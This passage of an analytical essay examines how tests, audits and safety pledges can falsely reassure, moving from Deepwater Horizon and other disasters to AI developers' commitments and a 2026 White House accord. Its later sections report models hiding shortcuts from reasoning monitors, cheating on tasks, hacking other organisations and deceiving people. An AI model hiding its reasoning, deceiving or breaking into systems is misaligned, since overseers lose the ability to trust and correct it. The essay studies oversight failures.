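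Halliburton, the contractor that supplied the cement, had already tested whether the foamed mixture would stay stable, and the first three tests showed that it would not. BP received one of these results, but there is no evidence that anyone there looked at it. For the fourth test, Halliburton doubled the time it spent preparing the mixture. The result was arguably acceptable, but it may not have been ready before the cement went into the well.

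Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating an unfavourable test until it gives a favourable result. If a test wrongly passes bad cement 20% of the time, bad cement tested up to four times has a 59% chance of getting a pass. Anyone who sees only the last result will think it is much stronger evidence than it is.

### A risk register that lost the workers

In the Australian case, officials had heard about the danger before the risk assessment began. In February 2009, the government announced that it would pay for home insulation to stimulate the economy. That month, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation, which can electrocute installers. Four young installers died in the Australian programme between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil with metal staples.

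The environment department held a risk workshop in early March, then hired consultants from Minter Ellison to help draw up a risk register, a list of what could go wrong. Early drafts included injury to installers. That item disappeared between 10.54 am and 12.05 pm on 27 March, according to The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*, and nobody restored it before the first death.

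One explanation is that the officials were listing risks to the federal government. Mondaq (2014) reports that they regarded injuries as a risk to the workers, which employers had to control. The consultant told the royal commission that the government could not manage a risk for someone else. The commissioner rejected this view, but it could explain how someone might delete the injury risk without thinking the work was safe.

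People who read about the register later had no such explanation. Briefings to the environment minister described the risk assessment as covering the full range of risks. According to The Conversation's *Royal commission says insulation deaths were fault of the government's program*, neither he nor the parliamentary secretary involved was specifically advised about the risk to installers before the first death. The assessment had left out a known danger, and a busy minister was unlikely to notice the omission.

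The consultants said afterwards that they had only guided the discussion and that the department's staff were supposed to identify the risks. The staff said they had hired the consultants as the experts. Both also relied on the Australian states to enforce their workplace safety laws. The number of insulation firms grew from 200 to 8,359. Until October, the government inspected fewer than 1% of installations, and its inspectors were looking mainly for fraud.

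Charles Haddon-Cave found a similar arrangement in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan. Fourteen men died in 2006 when leaking fuel caught fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case, a document arguing that the aircraft was safe to fly. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the defence ministry the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and relied on an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which approved them without checking them properly. All three assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service so long. The adviser made matters worse, because the ministry would have had more reason to read the reports carefully if it had known that nobody else had.

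### Fantasy documents and offices for show

An older idea in sociology overlaps with probative blindness. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans for disaster responses that nobody knows how to carry out, such as evacuating cities in a nuclear war or cleaning up an enormous oil spill. These plans mainly serve to persuade the public, and sometimes the planners themselves, that somebody is in control. BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the animals it might have to protect, although none live there.

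A fantasy document is a promise about what people will do after something goes wrong, whereas probative blindness affects attempts to find out whether something will go wrong. One can lead to the other. If officials test an evacuation plan with a drill but announce the date and use only volunteers who own cars, the drill will probably succeed whether or not the plan would work in a real emergency.

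John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations set up the offices and procedures outsiders expect because this makes them look legitimate. Those procedures often get in the way of the work, so managers keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers also avoid close inspection and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

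NASA's safety organisation resembled this decoupling in some ways. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that NASA's description of its own safety culture did not reflect reality. The investigators had expected safety staff to be deeply involved at every level of the shuttle's management, but found that they were not. Decoupling can exist without anyone feeling falsely secure, however. If everyone in a company knows that its safety office has no influence, those who worry will go on worrying. The office falsely reassures only people who take its existence as evidence that the danger is under control.

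### Did they believe what they wanted to believe?

Rae and Alexander's method can't show whether people's wishes misled them. They assume that everyone acted reasonably given their beliefs, because an outsider can't tell a reasonable mistake from deliberate neglect by actions alone. They also chose only cases that went badly. They suggest that blindness is more likely when people are already confident, when success means finding nothing, or when there is no time to fix any problems they find. But they add that these conditions are common wherever people work with dangerous systems, so we can't tell from four cases how much each contributed.

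The clearest sign of a motive would be that people examine bad news more severely than good news. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) showed this by having students test their own saliva with a paper strip that never changed colour. Students who believed this meant they had an enzyme deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to retest, than those who believed it meant they were healthy. The crew of Deepwater Horizon likewise questioned every failed test and then accepted a doubtful pass.

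Doubting a surprising result can be reasonable. Suppose a crew starts out 99% sure that its cement is good, and the test fails 10% of good seals and 90% of bad ones. After one failure, the crew should still be 92% sure. After three independent failures, it should be only 12% sure. The bladder effect, if real, would have kept producing the same false reading, so repeated failures would not have been independent. Trying another pipe was therefore a sensible way to check the idea, but stopping when the two pipes disagreed is harder to excuse.

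The men seem to have been sincere, and they were risking their own lives. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* recounts that one of BP's supervisors wrote to senior engineers less than a week after the blowout that he still believed in the bladder effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill* reports that the commission's investigators did not think greed had trumped safety, and were puzzled that experienced men had accepted the test. The men accepted it partly out of ignorance. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, the industry had no standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, and neither BP nor the rig's operator had formally trained its staff to do so.

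The crew's sincerity doesn't rule out a motive, since people who deceive themselves are sincere too. A failed test could have meant many days of repairs, so the crew had good reason to hope for a pass. Engelmann and colleagues used shocks to vary what people hoped to see while keeping the evidence the same. Nobody did this with the crew, so we can't tell from the readings alone how much their hopes mattered.

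The pressure on NASA's managers is better documented. Delaying the flight that followed the October foam loss could have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and upset the station's construction schedule. People under such pressure may knowingly take a risk, and NASA's formal listing of the foam as an "accepted risk" seems to suggest that its managers did. Rae and Alexander considered that reading but found no direct evidence that managers understood the danger. Several managers later called their decision a serious mistake. Bénabou counts Columbia as a case of shared denial, but habit and a tight schedule could have led to the same decision.

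Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Sandman (2015), in *Warning, or False Alarm*, writes that safety professionals tend to see a near miss as a warning, while most other people see it as evidence that the risk is low. He suggests that the interpretation depends on whether people already know that the behaviour often causes accidents. Managers could have read the foam strikes either way, and they had seen over a hundred safe landings.

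The mistake on the 787 can be explained without a motive, since engineers who trusted a poor test would have made it even if they had been indifferent to the result. The FAA is therefore the closest match to the error in the drone story, because it was worried, received an inadequate answer and stopped asking. But it might have accepted equally weak evidence of danger, and no record shows whether it would have.

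### What might help

Few remedies have good evidence behind them. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that the whole field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. Asking more experts may not help. Rae and Alexander (2017) point out in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that using experts, pooling their opinions and following a formal method all make people more confident in a risk estimate, and they question whether that confidence is justified.

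A popular suggestion is the pre-mortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has failed badly and write down why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. This is promising if people start out too confident, but losing confidence in a good plan would be a mistake. The experiment did not test whether people had found the plan's real weaknesses.

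Many companies give every worker authority to stop unsafe work. Everyone on Deepwater Horizon had it. It didn't help, because people use it only if they think the work is unsafe, and those in charge of the test thought the well had passed. A rule requiring them to consult someone elsewhere about any confusing result might have done more. Claims Journal (2011) reports that engineers who visited the rig that day later questioned the crew's interpretation, and that BP officials on shore said they would have insisted on more tests had anyone asked them. The officials said this after the explosion, when it was easy to be sure, but unlike the crew, they had not just spent three hours explaining the readings.

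Independence can also fail as a remedy. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA reorganised its safety work. Rae and Alexander report the Columbia board's view that faith in the new procedures then undermined any improvements.

The best evidence for independent checking comes from a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

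David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied randomly assigned workplace inspections in California. Injuries fell by about 9% at inspected firms compared with similar uninspected firms. The inspectors could impose fines and order changes, unlike the special adviser Amber wanted to appoint. Both studies suggest that outsiders can reduce harm if they don't depend on the firm and somebody acts on what they find. But pollution and common injuries are easy to count, and neither study shows that inspectors, who may share everyone else's mistaken assumptions, can recognise a rare disaster before it happens.

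An organisation can check its own tests more directly by planting known problems for them to find. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Passengers could not have learned this from watching the guards. GS Yuasa could have put a cell with known defects through its scanner, and Amber could have someone hide twenty flaws in a copy of the drones' software before the testers begin. If they find only two, she should not be reassured that they found nothing else. Finding eighteen would be evidence that the testers catch most flaws, but only of the kinds that somebody thought to hide.

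## Safety commitments at AI developers

AI developers promise safety to donors, employees, governments and the public, few of whom can inspect the systems. Company documents and news reports often show whether a promise changed what a company did, but seldom whether it made anyone stop worrying. That would have to happen before anyone could mistake the feeling that a risk is handled for a secure system.

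### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation worried about advanced AI, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. As part of the arrangement, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. It thought that if powerful AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups working only on reducing risk.

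Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave him one vote. In early 2018, OpenAI listed three other directors, co-founders Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. By 2021, the board had nine members. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment and future policy problems. From day to day he depended on persuasion, because he could not direct the research or decide how to spend the budget.

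Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and its rival DeepMind were the laboratories most worth getting close to. Two of these advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed these ties, and the advisers may well have been right, but they were not independent judges of their own employer.

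Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement more than its money. If so, the grant could have reassured outsiders who trusted the foundation's judgement. Hoffman inferred this from the terms of the deal and did not show that the grant had reassured anyone. The foundation doesn't seem to have considered the matter settled. It planned to review the grant informally every year, and the first question on its list was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, a question Amber also needed to ask about Topaz.

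Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023, she and three of the other five directors dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Toner and two of the directors who had voted with her soon left the board.

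These directors had far more formal authority than Amber's proposed Special Advisor on Robustness. They could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make the employees or the main investor accept the decision. They did not say they were acting because of a particular dangerous system, so we can't tell from this episode whether they could have stopped one. Still, anyone counting on the board to overrule the company's managers had less protection than its legal powers suggested.

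### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Computing power is expensive and other teams wanted it, so the promise sounded like a sacrifice.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites unnamed people who said the team never received the promised share. Quartz's summary of that report says that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its budget never came close to 20%. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a team member, who said the refusals had stopped them from doing their work. These accounts may come from some of the same people, so they don't necessarily confirm one another. But Leike said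 publicly, when he resigned in May 2024, that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Sutskever left that week too. Goldman (2024) reports that OpenAI then dissolved the team and planned to fold its work into the company's wider research. OpenAI did not immediately answer Quartz's request for comment.

The promise was also too vague for anyone to check. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it would become a smaller part of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about a quarter of one per cent of the total four years later.

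If these accounts are accurate, the commitment had much less effect than OpenAI led people to expect. There is little sign that it calmed anyone who would otherwise have acted. The month OpenAI announced it, Shapira argued in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the company should stop. The team itself, which was closest to the promise, kept asking for the computing power, and several of its members resigned. Unlike Amber, they checked whether a powerful ally had kept its word.

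### Anthropic's promise to pause

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

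Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the company kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. Its more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments.

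Anthropic gives two reasons for revising its policy. If it stopped development while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave it an incentive to misjudge its own models, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very costly protections or a pause. Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, led the work on the new version.

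Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. This was two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy. The timing would fit a company that was removing a source of bias from its assessments or one that was removing a rule it expected to find inconvenient, and the public documents don't show which motive mattered more.

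The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its protections in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could also relax them if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say many people still took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them. Some critics say people took jobs at Anthropic because of the promise, but they have given few specifics. If someone joined Anthropic instead of campaigning for a law because the promise had relieved a well-founded fear, that would come close to the error in the drone story. It would still matter whether they had read the footnote and whether the job was a sensible choice anyway.

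Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for a company to admit that it won't than to maintain a promise it won't keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report will attract much less attention than breaking a promise would. They also worry that other companies will drop their commitments without publishing anything in exchange.

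Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. By April 2026, it had met two by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for storing data could improve its safeguards. It could do both without knowing whether the research would work, and it has since replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals. Later that month, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of its directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. An outside review is a better check than another goal, provided the reviewers can see what Anthropic left out of the report.

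### When admitting a problem is costly

Anthropic worried that its old policy discouraged honest assessments, and training can similarly discourage AI models from reporting their reasoning honestly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop mentioning them.

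Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see an improvement either way. In an invented example, a model takes a shortcut on 100 of 1,000 tasks, both before and after the penalty. Before the penalty, its reasoning mentions 90 of the shortcuts, so 10 of the 910 tasks with clean reasoning (1.1%) contain one. Afterward, it mentions only 40, so 60 of the 960 tasks with clean reasoning (6.3%) contain one. The monitor would report fewer problems even though the tasks that looked clean were more likely to contain a shortcut.

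The parallel with a company is loose, because the model need not be trying to reassure anyone. But a rule that penalizes reporting a danger can reduce the reports without reducing the danger, whether it applies to a model's reasoning or a committee's assessment. Anthropic used this argument to justify removing the penalty. It could also have kept the penalty and given the assessment to somebody it wouldn't affect, as the researchers in Gujarat did with factory auditors.

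Testers can measure what a model does instead of relying on what it writes about itself. For example, they can give it tasks on which it could cheat and count how often it does. Even a low rate would add up for heavy users. If each run had an independent 1% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be about 63%.

These tests also have limits. Developers can train their models to do well in published scenarios, and a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Cheating on tasks is also only one kind of danger, and a low score is little evidence of whether thieves could steal the model. Still, unlike a promise, a test can produce a bad result for the company.

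### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, yet is racing to build it first. They accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

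The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the petition had at least 80 prominent signatories and that Anthropic did not immediately respond. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed it, said that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improving AI in public but boast to investors in private that it is their competitive advantage. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which published the drone dialogue, also signed.

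The signatories include people who want AI development to slow down, people who have argued for speeding it up, and some who run or helped to found other AI companies. They could all sign the paragraph while disagreeing about what Anthropic should do instead, much as officials could endorse a letter about unacceptable risks that didn't name any of those risks. The accusation about branding also includes the claim that Anthropic's reputation reassures investors, employees or the public more than it should. This is plausible, but the statement gives no evidence of what those people believed or would otherwise have done. The criticism of the policy doesn't need such evidence, because Anthropic's own documents show that it dropped the promise. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, because the company published the new version of the policy with its reasons.

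Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends building AI at a company that takes the danger seriously. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build AI and how societies govern it. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, a developer can reduce the total risk by testing its models carefully, protecting them from theft and holding them back when something looks wrong. It can also influence others. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after it published its own, and say that these frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. They also report that Karnofsky stresses how much work Anthropic's current protections took under the old policy. A company may do useful work because of a promise that it later weakens.

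Whether this outweighs the harm depends largely on how the careful company affects the race. Suppose that the first company to build an extremely powerful system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. If every company is careless, adding a careful one with a one in three chance of being first lowers the risk from 20% to about 17%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and each company's risk rises by a quarter, to 25% and 12.5%, the total is about 21%, slightly worse than without the careful company. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so Anthropic's defenders and critics could agree about how careful it is and still disagree about whether it should exist.

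Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also moved technical staff to safety work, began building computing systems that would make its models harder to steal, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. One reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*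 (2026) pointed out that these other measures are costly too.

A delay shows more commitment than a promise to delay, but this one is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even with a complete halt of six weeks, a year at the new pace would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old pace.

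The delay may have cost Anthropic's shareholders less than one might expect, since the share price rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though prices move for many reasons. Amodei says he will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the decision with Anthropic. In the same essay, he asks for laws that would take part of that decision away from the company, including ones that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and ban training or releasing models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

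### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which replaces it in later announcements. The accord describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider assess whether it works, and have independent directors make sure any problems get fixed.

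The signing came after a summer in which several of these companies' models broke into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. An OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion before OpenAI announced it. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. A Meta model got into another company's systems during a security test. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

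The day after the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). No company had yet hired an auditor under the accord. Zuckerberg was inviting people to feel safer, and we don't know how many did, but several experts did not. Ben Buchanan, who helped write a similar set of voluntary pledges for President Biden in 2023, told Sanger (*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026) that his colleagues had known even then that pledges alone would not be enough.

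The 2023 pledges are the nearest precedent. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that a year later, companies had made some progress on security and on testing their own models for weaknesses, but less on public reporting and on giving outsiders ways to report problems. It was unclear whether the pledges had caused any of this progress.

The new accord is weakly worded. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official's old team would have struck out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. Near the end, the signatories also say they are all committed to the measures,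 but the accord has no legal force or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord came without dates. On 3 December, the White House published some after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
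| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

As of 6 December, the commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. All six companies could therefore meet every deadline before any auditor reported. A company must hire an auditor before it can be audited, but a company that meant to ignore its auditor would probably hire one too, so the hiring alone is weak evidence, as Topaz's agreement was.

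Little is public about what the auditors may see. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories did not specify the auditors' qualifications, what makes them independent, how they should test or what they must report. The companies don't have to publish the results. The published text gives auditors no right to examine a particular model or to delay or stop a release. An auditor who finds a serious problem reports it to the independent directors, who are supposed to make sure it is fixed, but the accord doesn't specify what they must do if the managers refuse. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive but could not keep him from returning.

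Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to place outside experts inside their development process, with the power to raise the alarm. The four layers as published do not include this. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a similar arrangement, with "employee-like access" for evaluators, but as something the law should require.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of audit, so she gains if companies need more of them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) nevertheless warns that an honest audit could mislead people. A developer hires a firm to examine a narrow set of controls, the firm finds that they work, and customers take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, though the largest risks may have been outside the audit's scope. This is how probative blindness could arise under the accord. Desai wants auditors to state what they excluded, disclose their commercial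 ties and submit to independent review of their own work. A qualified, honest auditor might still miss a danger, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Companies sometimes act on bad news about their own models. In late September, OpenAI ended work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it often deceived people and covered up what it had done. No outside auditor had ordered OpenAI to do so. Sanger quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that there is a trade-off for anything regarding safety. It would be a good sign for the accord if, during 2027, an auditor's finding led a company to delay or withdraw a model it had wanted to release, and outsiders could learn of it. A year without such a case would be harder to interpret,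 because the models might all have been safe or the auditors might have missed the danger.

The companies could make a year in which auditors report no problems more informative by testing the auditors first. Anthropic could give its auditor a large sample of old test runs, including those in which its models broke into other organisations, without identifying those runs. An auditor who missed those break-ins would probably miss later ones too.
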